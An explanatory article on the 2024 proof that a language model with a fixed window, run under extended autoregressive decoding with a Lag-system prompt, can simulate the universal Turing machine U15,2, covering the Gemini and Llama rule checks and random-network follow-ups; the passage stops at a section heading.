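# Autoregressive language models as universal computers: the 2024 proof by Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini

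## What has to be shown, and how the 2024 paper removed the external memory

A computing system is universal if, given a suitable program and enough memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Ordinary laptops are universal, apart from the limit on their storage. In October 2024, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, computer scientists at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta, argued that gemini-1.5-pro-001, a commercial language model Google had already released, is universal too. Their paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, argues that the model can run any algorithm on any input, with its weights unchanged and no memory beyond the text it reads and writes.

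A language model takes text, divided into short units called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Its weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine those probabilities. To get a longer answer, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and calls the model again. This loop is called autoregressive decoding. The model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, but a computation may need to return to any part of an input of any length.

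### Turing machines and universality

A proof needs a definition of "any computation", and the standard one comes from Alan Turing's 1936 work. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in one square. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

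The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two numbers. It represents a number n by n + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 starts as a block of four ones, a zero, and a block of five ones. The machine erases the first one, moves right to the zero and replaces it with a one. The tape now holds a single block of nine ones, which is one too many, so the machine returns to the left end and erases another. The remaining eight ones represent 7. The program is a table of six entries that works for any two numbers.

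This machine can only add. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes on its tape a coded description of another Turing machine, together with that machine's input, and imitates that machine step by step. It treats a program as data, an idea that De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, connects with John von Neumann's design for the stored-program computer. Researchers have since competed to find very small universal machines. The 2024 proof uses one called U15,2, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states and 2 tape symbols, so a table of 30 entries, one of which is the instruction to halt, describes everything it does. Any system that reproduces those entries faithfully, on a tape that can grow as needed, can imitate every Turing machine.

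Going from "every Turing machine" to "every algorithm" requires one more premise, the Church-Turing thesis, which is the claim that every computable problem has a Turing machine that computes it. Most computer scientists accept the thesis, but nobody can prove it, because the informal notion of a computable problem has no mathematical definition. The thesis concerns what a machine can compute, not how or how fast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a function can count as computable even if computing it would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

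### Why a fixed window is not enough

A model with a vocabulary of K tokens and a window of N tokens has at most K^N possible full windows. Under greedy decoding, the model always emits the most probable next token, so the same window always leads to the same output. If the model keeps writing, each window determines the next, and after at most K^N steps a window must recur. From then on the text repeats forever, unless the model has already stopped. K^N is enormous for any real model, but it is fixed, while the number of configurations a Turing machine can have is unlimited.

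Schuurmans (2023) states in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such machines cannot do some simple tasks. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, give the example of deciding whether the second half of a string is the first half in reverse. There are more than a million possible first halves of twenty bits, so an automaton with a million states must end up in the same state after two different ones, and from then on it cannot distinguish them. For a similar reason, it cannot check the sum of two binary numbers once the numbers are long enough.

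A longer window gives the automaton more states, but it is still a finite automaton. Compressing old text into a summary whenever the window fills up, as several coding assistants do, doesn't help either. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed model used this way still needs only constant memory, however long its input. Many earlier proofs of universality for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, avoided the limit by letting the window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the input. Cui and colleagues object that such a proof describes a family of ever larger models, one for each input length, rather than a single model that anybody could deploy. Other proofs depend on weights designed for the purpose, so they don't show whether a trained model with different weights is universal.

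The proof must therefore show that one existing model, with frozen weights, finite precision and a fixed window, can reproduce a universal machine on inputs of every length when combined with whatever passes text to and from it. In their survey, Cui and colleagues find only two works that establish universality around a fixed transformer. Schuurmans wrote the first and co-wrote the second.

### The 2023 result: a model with a dictionary

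The first of these, from January 2023, supplied the missing memory from outside the model. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions, to an associative read-write memory. This is a dictionary that maps names to values and can hold any number of entries. The setup follows von Neumann's stored-instruction design of 1945. The language model serves as the processor, the dictionary serves as working memory, and the instructions are prompts stored in the dictionary beside the data.

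Each cycle starts with the prompt in a dictionary entry called `op`. A short Python program fills in the variables that the prompt mentions and sends the result to the model. The program then searches the reply for assignments such as `x = "value"` and increments such as `i += 1`, and applies them to the dictionary. One of the assignments normally puts a new prompt into `op`. The cycle repeats until `op` contains the word "halt".

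To run U15,2 on this computer, Schuurmans stored each square of the tape as a dictionary entry under its number, kept the position of the machine's head in an entry called `i`, and wrote fifteen prompts, one for each state. Every prompt opens with the same worked examples of assignments and conditions, followed by the rule for its state. In state A, for example, if the machine reads 0, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state B; if it reads 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. The prompt for A sets a variable called `result` to a string that encodes the first action. It then gives a condition that changes `result` to the string for the second action if the scanned symbol equals 1, and ends with a request for the value of `result`.

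If the head is at square 42 and the square holds a 1, the Python program reads 42 from `i` and 1 from entry 42, then pastes the 1 into the prompt, where the condition becomes `1==1`. The model should answer with the second string. If it does, the program writes 1 into entry 42, raises `i` to 43 and puts the prompt for A back into `op`, exactly as U15,2 would.

Each cycle corresponds to one step of U15,2, so if every possible step is right, a run of any length is right by induction. This means a finite check is enough. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but state F acts the same way on both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans sent all 29 prompts to the model with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, and got the correct string each time.

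The behaviour was still brittle, and some other models failed. The prompts had to be so terse that they were ugly. Schuurmans could not get the model to handle if-then-else conditions reliably, so the prompts use only if-then conditions. The same difficulty ruled out a straightforward simulation of a smaller universal machine with six states and four symbols, because each state needs three conditions in a row.

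A more serious doubt is whether the universality came from the Python program. Schuurmans had anticipated this and confined the program to regular expressions, which are text patterns that a finite automaton can match, so that the outside code alone could not be universal. He limited nested lookups to two levels for the same reason. But the program still found the scanned square, read it, overwrote it, and did the arithmetic on the head's position, a number with no upper limit. The model was never given the tape. It only evaluated a condition such as `1==1` and copied one of two strings already in the prompt, and in state F there was only one string to copy.

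Schuurmans and colleagues make this criticism themselves in the 2024 paper. They write that the parsers "offload computational responsibility from the language model", and this weakens the earlier result. They considered it still an open question whether an "unaided" model could be universal.

### Three ways of decoding

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini dropped the dictionary and the parsers and used the text itself as memory. This text, called the memory string, consists of the input and all the output appended to it. It can grow far longer than the context window, so the proof depends on which part the model reads at each step.

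The table shows the first four steps of three decoding procedures on the input a b c d e f, with a window of two symbols. The letters from g onwards only show the order in which new symbols arrive, so the g in one column may be a different symbol from the g in another.

| Step | Ordinary decoding | Generalized decoding | Extended decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads e f, appends g | reads a b, appends g | reads a b, appends g |
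| 2 | reads f g, appends h | reads b c, appends h | reads b c, appends h i |
| 3 | reads g h, appends i | reads c d, appends i | reads c d, appends j |
| 4 | reads h i, appends j | reads d e, appends j | reads d e, appends k |

Under ordinary decoding, the model receives only the latest symbols, so the first four letters of the input cannot affect the result.

Generalized autoregressive decoding starts the window at the front of the string, moves it forward one symbol per step, and appends each new symbol to the end of the string. With a two-symbol window and the input a b c d e f, the model has seen the whole input by the fifth step. On the sixth it reads f g, where g is the first symbol it generated, and from then on it reads its own earlier output, which it can use as notes. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that this may look odd, because the model was trained to predict the symbol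 right after the window. After a b that symbol would be c, but the procedure puts the prediction after f.

Generalized decoding lets the model process strings longer than its window, but its working memory stays the same size as the input. Each step leaves one symbol behind and adds one, so the stretch from the start of the window to the end of the string stays six symbols long. A Turing machine with the same restriction, which can use only the stretch of tape its input occupies, is called a linear bounded automaton. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a suitable set of responses, with a window of two symbols and one symbol of output, can simulate any linear bounded automaton. They also prove that no set of responses can do more if each step appends only one symbol. Such a model is not universal, because a Turing machine can solve some problems that a linear bounded automaton cannot.

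Extended autoregressive decoding removes the restriction by allowing more than one symbol per step. In the second step of the example, the model reads b c and emits h, i and a halt token, which ends the step and is discarded. (A separate set of halt symbols, which do go into the string, ends the whole computation.) The live part of the string grows from six symbols to seven. Generalized decoding could not do this by producing i one step later, because the window would have moved to c d, and the second symbol may depend on b. Schuurmans and colleagues call the extension a technicality, but it makes the difference between a linear bounded automaton and a universal machine. It also makes the procedure match the Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963 and on which the proof relies.

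According to Schuurmans and colleagues, generalized decoding reduces to ordinary decoding whenever the input fits in the window. A follow-up paper, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), gives the stricter condition that the input and output together must fit. The difference seems to come from what each paper treats as ordinary decoding: the 2024 paper assumes a decoder that drops its oldest symbols once the window is full, while the 2026 paper describes one that normally stops at that point. Lewandowski and colleagues also note that language models already use a halt token to end their replies, so a single call under extended decoding is an ordinary call, and only the choice of text for the next call is new.

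The simulation never runs under the conditions where the new decoding and the old one agree, because the 2024 proof uses a window of two symbols and its construction needs a memory string of at least three. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini chose to pass the string to the model two symbols at a time. The size of Gemini's real context window, which has to hold much more than two symbols, did not require this.

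### What remains outside the weights

The program that the model executes is in the system prompt, not in its weights. This prompt is a fixed text containing the complete set of rules for imitating U15,2, and the procedure places it in front of the two symbols in the window before every call. The model must then find the rule that fits and give its output.

Each symbol in the construction is a triple of smaller marks, which is awkward for a model to write, so Schuurmans and colleagues use a codebook that assigns a pair of tokens to every triple. As with any universal machine, somebody must also translate the problem into the input format of U15,2 and choose the square where its head starts. Both translations happen before the run begins. During the run, the decoder keeps the temperature at zero and the random seeds fixed. A simple loop stores the memory string, advances the window, strips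 the halt token, appends the reply and checks for a halt symbol.

Set beside the 2023 design, the work divides as follows.

| Task | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the tape | dictionary | memory string |
| Finding the scanned symbol | Python program, by its address | loop, which passes every neighbouring pair to the model in turn |
| Choosing what to write and the next state | model | model |
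| Moving the head | Python program, by adding or subtracting 1 | model, by changing marks inside the symbols over many steps |
| Recording the result | Python program, at a given address | loop, always at the end of the string |
| Noticing the end | Python program | loop |

Cui and colleagues divide any deployed system of this kind into the model, the decoding rule and a context manager, the procedure that determines the model's next input and where its output goes. They warn that an unrestricted context manager makes the question trivial, because if it can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever model it contains. The 2024 loop is much more restricted. It performs the same few operations at every step and uses the meaning of the symbols only to detect when a reply or the computation has ended, whereas the 2023 Python program had to follow addresses that changed from step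 to step. But the loop still holds all the memory beyond the two symbols in the window, and without it the model is a finite automaton.

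## How a Turing machine is turned into rules for a Lag system

### Lag systems

A Lag system is a finite list of rules for rewriting a string. Each rule has the form x₁…x_N → y, where N is the size of the window. If the string begins with x₁…x_N, the system appends y to the end and deletes the first symbol. For example, the rule ab → ca turns abb into bbca. The system then applies the rule that matches the new beginning, bb. It stops when no rule matches or when a halt symbol appears. Every system in the proof is deterministic, so no two rules have the same left-hand side.

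Lag systems derive from the tag systems of the logician Emil Post. According to Wolfram Science's *History [of tag systems]*, Post began studying tag systems in 1920 as simplified versions of certain rules in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. He published on them in 1943. In a tag system, the first symbol alone determines which rule applies, and a fixed number of symbols is then deleted from the front. If that number is two, every second symbol is deleted without having had any effect. In *Tag Systems and Lag Systems* (1963), Wang proposed using several symbols to determine the rule but deleting only the first. Wang considered this less wasteful because no symbol is skipped.

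Wang also proved that a lag system with a window of two symbols, appending at most two per step, can be universal. That proof uses an unusual intermediate machine, which prints symbols at the right end of a string and deletes them from the left. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini started from an ordinary Turing machine instead, because a machine as small as U15,2 gives a list of rules short enough to fit in a prompt.

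### What Proposition 1 shows

A Lag system works almost exactly like extended autoregressive decoding. The decoder keeps the symbols it has passed while the Lag system deletes them, but this doesn't affect the computation because no later step reads them.

In Proposition 1, Schuurmans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic language model with a window of N symbols, there is a Lag system that reads the same windows and appends the same outputs at every step, provided the input has at least N symbols. They construct the Lag system by giving the model every possible window and recording each response as a rule. An alphabet of 1,000 symbols and a window of two produce a million rules. Both procedures start from the same string, and if their strings match before a step, they also match after it, so they match throughout.

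The proposition shows that some Lag system can compute whatever the model computes under extended decoding, but it doesn't show that any model is universal. Even a model that outputs the letter a for every window has a matching Lag system, though a useless one. Proving a model universal requires first writing the rules of a universal Lag system, then showing that the model reproduces every one of them.

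### A tape that rotates

If a Lag system appends each symbol it deletes, its string behaves as a circular queue. For example, s₁ s₂ s₃ becomes s₂ s₃ s₁, then s₃ s₁ s₂, then s₁ s₂ s₃ again. Every symbol regularly comes to the front, where a rule can change it.

A finite-state machine with a queue can simulate any Turing machine, a result known since the 1970s. Such a machine stores its state outside the queue. But a Lag system keeps only its string from one step to the next, just as a language model keeps only the text between calls. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore had to put the Turing machine's state into the string along with its tape.

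Each symbol of their Lag system is a triple. It holds a tape symbol, a machine state and a control mark, and the last two are usually blank. Exactly one triple holds a state when a simulated step begins, and its position shows where the head of the Turing machine is. A final triple holds the delimiter #, which marks the end of the tape used so far. If the tape of U15,2 reads 1 1 0 and the machine is in state C on the second square, the string is

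(1, –, –) (1, C, –) (0, –, –) (#, –, –).

Each rule has a window of two triples and appends a new version of the first, which may depend on the second. Information can therefore pass from a triple to its left-hand neighbour in a single step, but it cannot move right as directly.

This makes a left move easy. In the table below, a control mark L sits on the third of four symbols and has to move to the second. The small l means the move is complete.

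| Steps taken | String | What the last rule did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s₁ s₂ s₃(L) s₄ | |
| 1 | s₂ s₃(L) s₄ s₁ | copied s₁, because neither symbol in the window had a mark |
| 2 | s₃(L) s₄ s₁ s₂(l) | put l on s₂, because its neighbour had L |
| 3 | s₄ s₁ s₂(l) s₃ | removed L from s₃ |

One more step would bring s₁ back to the front, with the mark now on s₂.

A left move of the Turing machine combines this with a change of state and tape symbol. In state C, when U15,2 reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves left and enters state E. In the four-triple example above, the first rotation replaces (1, C, –) by (0, E, L). During the second rotation, the triple to its left takes over the state E, and the old triple loses both its state and its mark. After eight steps the string is

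(1, E, –) (0, –, –) (0, –, –) (#, –, –),

which is the correct next configuration. A string of n triples needs two rotations, or 2n steps.

### Moving right by going left

To move the head right, the system has to mark the right-hand neighbour of the current triple. When the current triple is at the front, its neighbour is also in the window, but the rule rewrites only the current triple. One step later the neighbour is at the front, but the current triple has moved to the end of the string.

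Schuurmans and colleagues solve this by sending a mark left around the circle until it reaches the place on its right. On a circle of ten symbols, nine places to the left is the same as one place to the right. Each move of one place to the left takes nine steps, just as it took three steps for the string of four symbols in the table above. After nine moves the mark reaches the right-hand neighbour of its starting point, and after a tenth, 90 steps in all, it returns to where it began.

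The construction also leaves a stationary mark on the starting symbol, because otherwise nothing would indicate where the circulating mark should stop. When the circulating mark reaches the right-hand neighbour, the starting symbol comes to the front with that neighbour beside it, and a rule can apply to that pair. But the rule still can't change the neighbour. It can only start another signal to the left, and by the time this signal has gone round the circle, the circulating mark has moved on.

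The solution is a second circulating mark that moves much more slowly. It moves one place to the left each time the fast mark passes it, which happens once every 90 steps. It begins just to the left of the starting symbol and reaches the right-hand neighbour after eight 90-step cycles. The rule for the starting symbol then sends out what Schuurmans and colleagues call a "victory" pulse. The pulse travels left around the circle while the slow mark stays in place, and reaches it from the other side. A rule then turns the slow mark into the sign that the move to the right is complete, and the other marks disappear. Schuurmans and colleagues compare the two circulating marks to the second hand and minute hand of a clock, both running counterclockwise.

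The eight cycles and the ninth for the pulse take 810 steps. Changing the state, clearing up and returning the string to its original alignment bring the total to 840. The step counts for a string of n triples, including the delimiter, are as follows.

| Move of the Turing machine | Steps of the Lag system | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2n | 20 | 200 |
| Right, on tape already in use | n(n − 1)² + 3n | 840 | 980,400 |
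| Right, onto new tape | n(n − 1)² + 4n | 850 | 980,500 |

Each step of the Lag system is one call to the language model. With a string of 100 triples, a single right move takes nearly a million calls, and 14 of the 29 working entries in the table of U15,2 are right moves. U15,2 also needs many steps to imitate one step of another machine. The method is therefore too slow for practical use, but it still counts as universal because universality sets no limit on time.

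The printed construction has a small gap. The rule that begins a left move does not cover the case where the head is right next to the delimiter. U15,2 can reach this case. If it reads a 0 in state B on the last square, it moves right onto a new blank square and enters state C, in which it moves left from a blank. The omission looks like a slip, since the rule that ends a left move does allow for the delimiter. Fifteen more rules, one for each left-moving entry of U15,2, would close the gap.

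### A faster simulation with a longer window

A right move takes many steps because each step can read so little of the string. A model whose window covers the whole queue can read the oldest and newest symbols at once. If the newest token also records the Turing machine's state, the model can carry the state forward without sending marks around the string. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) uses a queue this way. Simulating one step of a Turing machine that uses s squares of memory then takes on the order of s tokens, compared with roughly the cube of the string's length for a right move in the 2024 construction.

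Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reduced the work per simulated step much further. They divide the tape at the head into two stacks, one for each side, with the squares nearest the head on top. They then spread each stack over several queues of increasing size and keep the top of the stack in the smallest. If the machine uses a million squares and each stack has three queues, the queues hold on the order of a hundred, ten thousand and a million symbols. Most steps require rotating only the smallest queue. The simulation moves symbols to or from a larger queue only when a smaller one fills up or runs empty, which happens rarely enough that the average work per step stays on the order of a hundred operations.

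More levels reduce the number of tokens per step further, but each additional queue needs an attention head, a component of a transformer that retrieves information from earlier tokens. Li and Wang prove that simulating a Turing machine with k tapes takes at most a constant times s^(6k/K) tokens per step, where s is the number of memory squares and K is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. For a machine with two tapes and K = 6,000, the exponent is 1/500, so s^(6k/K) is at most 2 for any memory up to 2^500 squares. Li and Wang regard values of K in the thousands as typical of modern language models.

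This efficiency requires a window of s + 1 tokens, which grows with the memory that the computation uses. The positional encoding, which gives the network information about the distance between tokens, also has to fit the lengths of the queues, so the memory bound must be known before the run begins. Li and Wang still describe the transformer as having constant size, because the number and precision of its learned parameters don't change. Cui and colleagues place their earlier construction among those that use a larger model for longer inputs. Li and Wang designed the weights by hand and leave open whether ordinary training would find them. Their result shows that a transformer can simulate each step of a Turing machine efficiently, but it can't replace the 2024 construction, which is extremely slow and works with one fixed window for every input.

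### One symbol per step or two

Each rule so far appends one triple, which keeps the string the same length. The string must grow when the Turing machine moves right onto new tape. This move puts the new state on the delimiter. When that triple next comes to the front, a special rule appends two triples: a blank square in the new state and a new delimiter. This makes the string one triple longer. Of the 2027 rules in the construction for U15,2, only 16 append two triples.

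Without those 16 rules the string never grows, and the system can simulate any linear bounded automaton but nothing more powerful. A longer window doesn't change this, because it lets each rule depend on more of the string but gives the system no more room to write.

Such a system can't be universal, by a counting argument like the one for a fixed window. With K different symbols, there are only K^n strings of length n, so a run that hasn't stopped after K^n steps must be repeating itself. We can therefore always determine whether the system will halt, but Turing proved that no method can do this for all Turing machines. Schuurmans and colleagues reach the same conclusion from formal language theory. Wang had already shown in 1963 that the halting problem is decidable for lag systems that never append more than one symbol.

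The same theorem of Wang's also makes halting decidable for every lag system that always appends at least one symbol. The rules for U15,2 always append something, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because Wang required a rule for every possible combination of symbols in the window. A system of that kind can stop only when its string becomes shorter than the window, which can't happen if the string never shrinks. In Wang's own universal system, some rules append nothing, so the string can shrink. Schuurmans and colleagues instead leave some combinations without a rule, including a 1 in state J with no control mark, the situation in which U15,2 halts. Whether the run ever gets there is as hard to decide as whether U15,2 halts. A language model will produce some output for any window, so in the version that runs on a model, the decoder has to recognise this triple and end the run.

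### A 4-gram model is enough

A K-gram model can represent the rules of a Lag system, so the construction does not require a neural network. K-gram models are a much older kind of language model and amount to lookup tables. They predict each token from the K − 1 tokens before it, usually by counting how often short sequences occur in a collection of text. A 3-gram model can represent a rule that reads two symbols and appends one, because the rule involves a sequence of three symbols. A rule that reads two symbols and appends two needs a 4-gram model.

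Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that a 4-gram model with the right table can simulate any Turing machine under extended greedy decoding, so a very simple language model is enough. Under generalized decoding, no K-gram model is universal, however large K is.

Cui and colleagues prove that, for any table assigning one output token to each pair of input tokens, there is a transformer that reproduces the table under greedy decoding. This is enough to simulate a linear bounded automaton. They don't prove the version with two output tokens, which they note would give a universal system. They also sketch a way to keep ordinary next-token prediction, in which the context manager decodes twice and discards one of the tokens. These results concern transformers with weights chosen to fit the table. Gemini's weights came from training on other tasks, so Schuurmans and colleagues had to put the table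 in the prompt and test whether the model would follow it.

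## How a model is checked against the rules

### The check on Gemini

The 2,027 rules for U15,2 use an alphabet of 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues needed many more rules in their earlier attempts and expect the list can shrink further.

The codebook encodes each symbol as two tokens, so a window takes four tokens, and a correct reply takes two or four tokens plus the halt token. Suppose the codebook encodes (1, –, –) as k 3 and (0, –, –) as m 8. The rule that copies a 1 in front of a 0 is then k 3 m 8 → k 3. When the model receives k 3 m 8 after the system prompt, it should output k 3 and then the halt token.

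Most rules take six tokens each and the 16 that append two symbols take eight, so the whole list is 12,194 tokens long, not counting separators between rules. The system prompt contains more than one copy of the list, presumably because the model looked up rules more reliably that way. Only the last four tokens of the input change from call to call.

Schuurmans and colleagues arrived at this prompt "after some experimentation". They then sent the left-hand side of each rule to gemini-1.5-pro-001, with the temperature at zero and the random seeds fixed, and compared the reply with the right-hand side. All 2027 replies were correct. The paper's main theorem, that the model can simulate U15,2 on any input, depends on this result. Each question is a simple lookup, but the proof would fail if even one reply were wrong, and an accuracy of 99.9 percent would leave about two wrong.

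### Why a finite check covers every input

At each call, the model receives only the system prompt and two symbols. The input doesn't include the length of the memory string or the number of steps so far, so a deterministic model gives the same reply to the same two symbols at step 5 and at step 5 billion. By the same induction as in the 2023 proof, such a model will carry out a run of any length correctly if it applies every rule correctly once.

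An alphabet of 262 symbols allows 68,644 two-symbol windows, and the rules cover about 3 percent of them. The model's outputs for the other windows don't matter as long as a correct run never reaches those windows.

The list of rules therefore has to be complete, and testing the model on the list can't show whether it is. The printed construction omits left moves that start next to the delimiter. If the list that Schuurmans and colleagues tested has the same gap, some runs will reach a window that wasn't in the tests. Gemini might well have produced the right reply by generalizing from similar rules, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

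The argument also depends on U15,2 being universal. In *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (2009), Neary and Woods wrote out the proof of correctness for a different machine, with nine states and three symbols. They state that the proof carries over to U15,2 in a straightforward way, and they tested all their machines extensively by computer.

The damage from a wrong reply depends on the rule. If the model failed to copy a 1 followed by a 0, it would corrupt almost any tape within one rotation. A mistake in one of the 16 rules that append two symbols would show up only when the tape grew while the machine was entering one particular state. Someone who tested the model by running sample programs could easily miss such a mistake, which is a good reason to test the rules one by one.

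The replies also have to be the same every time, which is harder to guarantee. A language model computes its probabilities by adding up many numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. On a hosted service, that order can depend on how the provider groups different customers' requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, even at temperature zero.

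Rare errors matter because the simulation takes so many calls to the model. If the model gave a wrong reply at random once in a million calls, the chance of at least one error during a single right move on a string of 100 triples would be about 62 percent. One pass through the 2027 rules would almost certainly show no errors at that rate, and Schuurmans and colleagues report no repeated passes.

Occasional errors need not count against the model's universality if the theorem is about the function that the model's weights define, computed the same way every time. Ordinary computers make occasional hardware errors too, and nobody denies that they are universal. On that reading, though, the check has to use a copy of the model whose arithmetic the tester controls, and users of a hosted model don't have one.

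### Repeating the check on an open model

An outsider would need the system prompt, the codebook and access to the model to repeat the 2024 check. The 2024 paper doesn't include the prompt, and Google has since withdrawn the model. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that third parties can no longer verify the Gemini result, but they describe that result differently. They name the model as Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, rather than the 2024 paper's 001, and give the number of rules as 1857. They may be referring to a second check that they never published separately, or one of the papers may have the wrong version number.

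In January 2026, they reported the same kind of check on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

| | 2024 check | 2026 check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gemini-1.5-pro-001 | Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct |
| Production rules | 2027 | 1857 |
| Rules that append two symbols | 16 | 14 |
| Symbols | 262 | 249 |
| Correct replies | all | all |
| Weights available | no | yes |
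| System prompt | not in the paper | promised, with no link |

Lewandowski and colleagues found the new system prompt by an automated search. The search started from a description of the task in ordinary language and used the rules that the model had got wrong as feedback for the next attempt. Tuning and testing the prompt on the same 1857 rules is acceptable here because those rules are everything the model has to get right. In most machine learning experiments it would be a serious flaw, because the system might fail on new cases. The result still covers only one model with one carefully fitted prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that almost all released language models would pass, each perhaps with its own prompt, and the Llama result is one more case that supports this prediction. Neither paper reports how many other models or prompts failed.

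Open weights remove the main obstacle to an independent check, because the tester can hold the software, hardware and numerical precision constant. But the tester also needs the prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues state that they will release all code and data, including the prompt and a verification script, but their paper has no link to them. Until they release the prompt, a tester can generate the rules from the printed construction and search for a new prompt. Finding one that works would confirm that Llama can be made to follow the rules, but it wouldn't confirm the reported run.

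### Why the number of rules changed

Neither paper explains why the same machine needs 2027 rules in one and 1857 in the other. The construction does allow a partial recount.

The rules that append two symbols apply after a right move has put a state on the delimiter #. The window then also contains the first square of the tape, which holds a 0 or a 1, so each state that U15,2 can enter by moving right needs two such rules.

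The table that Neary and Woods published has 14 rules with a right move. In the lettering of the later papers, four of them lead to state A, three to L, three to N, and one each to B, C, M and O. The prompts that Schuurmans wrote for the 2023 proof contain the same moves and lead to the same seven states.

The size of the alphabet follows from the table as well.

| Kind of symbol | Number |
|---|---|
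| A tape symbol (0, 1 or #) alone | 3 |
| A tape symbol with one of 15 states | 45 |
| Symbols marked for a left move | 12 |
| Symbols used in right moves: 3 tape symbols, 9 control marks, 7 states | 189 |
| Total | 249 |

The third row is 12 and not 15 because some left moves write the same digit and enter the same state.

Both results agree with the 2026 paper, so its figures fit the construction printed in 2024 better than the 2024 figures do. An eighth state entered by a right move would account for the 16 rules, and a single wrong direction in the table could produce such a state. But the extra state would also add 27 symbols, bringing the alphabet to about 276, well above 262. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

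If the 2024 list contains 170 unnecessary rules for windows that never occur, the discrepancy is harmless, and Gemini passed a longer test than it needed to. If the list came from a faulty copy of the table, Gemini followed the rules of some other machine, which might not be universal. Examining the list would show which happened. The Llama check is easier to verify, because anyone can derive two of its three counts from the published table.

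### Networks with random weights

Schuurmans and colleagues ended the 2024 paper with a conjecture they called extreme. They proposed that a language model is already a universal computer "with probability nearly 1" before training, when its weights are random numbers, and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. They had no proof either way. By August 2025, Schuurmans presented universality "even without pre-training" as an established result in the abstract of his talk *Language Models and Computation*. The experiments behind it appeared in the 2026 paper.

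An untrained network can't follow written instructions, so Lewandowski and colleagues dropped the system prompt and trained the codebook instead. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each symbol of the Lag system into a vector (a list of numbers). The two vectors in the window go into the random network, which returns another vector. The procedure rounds this to the nearest vector in the codebook, and a second small network, the decoder, turns the result back into a symbol. During training, an optimizer repeatedly runs through all 1857 rules, measures the errors and slightly adjusts the encoder and decoder, leaving the random network unchanged.

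They tried three designs for the random network:

- An attention network uses the mechanism at the heart of transformers, here with eight attention heads.
- A recurrent network reads the symbols one at a time and updates an internal state after each.
- A "meta network" uses the weights of a small linear network as its internal state, and adjusts them by a step of gradient descent as it reads each symbol. It goes back to its original random weights before every new window.

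A single number, the dimension, sets the length of the vectors and the size of each network's internal variables. Lewandowski and colleagues used 30 random initializations and allowed at most 20,000 training iterations per run. Some runs found a working codebook after about 1,000 iterations. At a dimension of 64, every run of every design ended with all 1857 rules correct. Below a minimum dimension, which differed between the designs, some runs failed. A working codebook may still exist for these smaller networks, because the optimizer may not have found it in time.

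Thirty successes out of thirty are good evidence that success is common at this size. If the true success rate were 90 percent, thirty straight successes would happen about 4 percent of the time. At 95 percent, they would happen about one time in five, so the experiment can't distinguish a true rate of 95 percent from one that is "nearly 1". The networks are also tiny compared with a commercial language model. The improvement with size suggests that larger random networks would do at least as well, but nobody has reported testing one.

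### How much of the rule table the codebook carries

The random weights contain no information about U15,2, because nobody consulted the rules when choosing them. But they reproduce every rule when combined with the codebook. So all the information specific to the rule table must have come from the codebook, which the optimizer fitted to those rules.

The codebook is more than large enough to hold the rule table. At a dimension of 64, the vectors for 249 symbols contain 15,936 numbers. If the right-hand side of each of the 1857 rules could be any of the 249 symbols, writing them all out would take about 15,000 bits, or roughly one bit per number in the codebook. The real table needs fewer bits because it is very regular, with most of its rules copying a symbol or changing one mark.

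The codebook could not produce the correct outputs alone, because the encoder converts each of the two symbols separately, while the correct output often depends on both. Only the random network combines the two vectors. It can do so in any way that lets the optimizer arrange the vectors so that each combination is closest to the right answer. A natural control would be to replace the random network with something much simpler, such as a weighted sum of the two vectors, and train a codebook for that. Lewandowski and colleagues don't report such a control. If it also worked, we would learn little from the experiment about neural networks in particular.

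In the Llama check, the rule table also comes from outside the weights, and every universal computer needs a program from somewhere. But Llama gets the rules as a readable list, along with a codebook that someone fixed by hand, and still has to look up the right entry. For the random network, which gets no list, an optimizer that already had all the answers fitted the codebook to that one network over up to 20,000 rounds.

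The codebook also performs a function normally built into the model. An ordinary language model picks its next token by comparing its output with a vector for each token. Training sets these vectors along with the model's other weights. In the experiment, the optimizer trained the corresponding vectors and left only the middle of the system random.

Whether the 2024 conjecture holds therefore depends on what it means for a random model to be universal. If the network only needs some codebook that makes it follow the rules, the experiment supports the conjecture well, at least for small networks. If the model must keep its own random token vectors and respond to a prompt made of ordinary tokens, as Gemini and Llama did, the conjecture is still untested. Testing this stronger version would require leaving every weight random and searching only for the prompt.

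## Whether the model does the computing, and what follows for its limits

In the Gemini and Llama checks, the system prompt supplied the rules and a loop outside the model supplied the memory. The model chose what to append at each step. Someone who accepts the proof can still doubt that the model's part amounts to much computing, or that it shows what language models can do in ordinary use.

### How much the loop contributes

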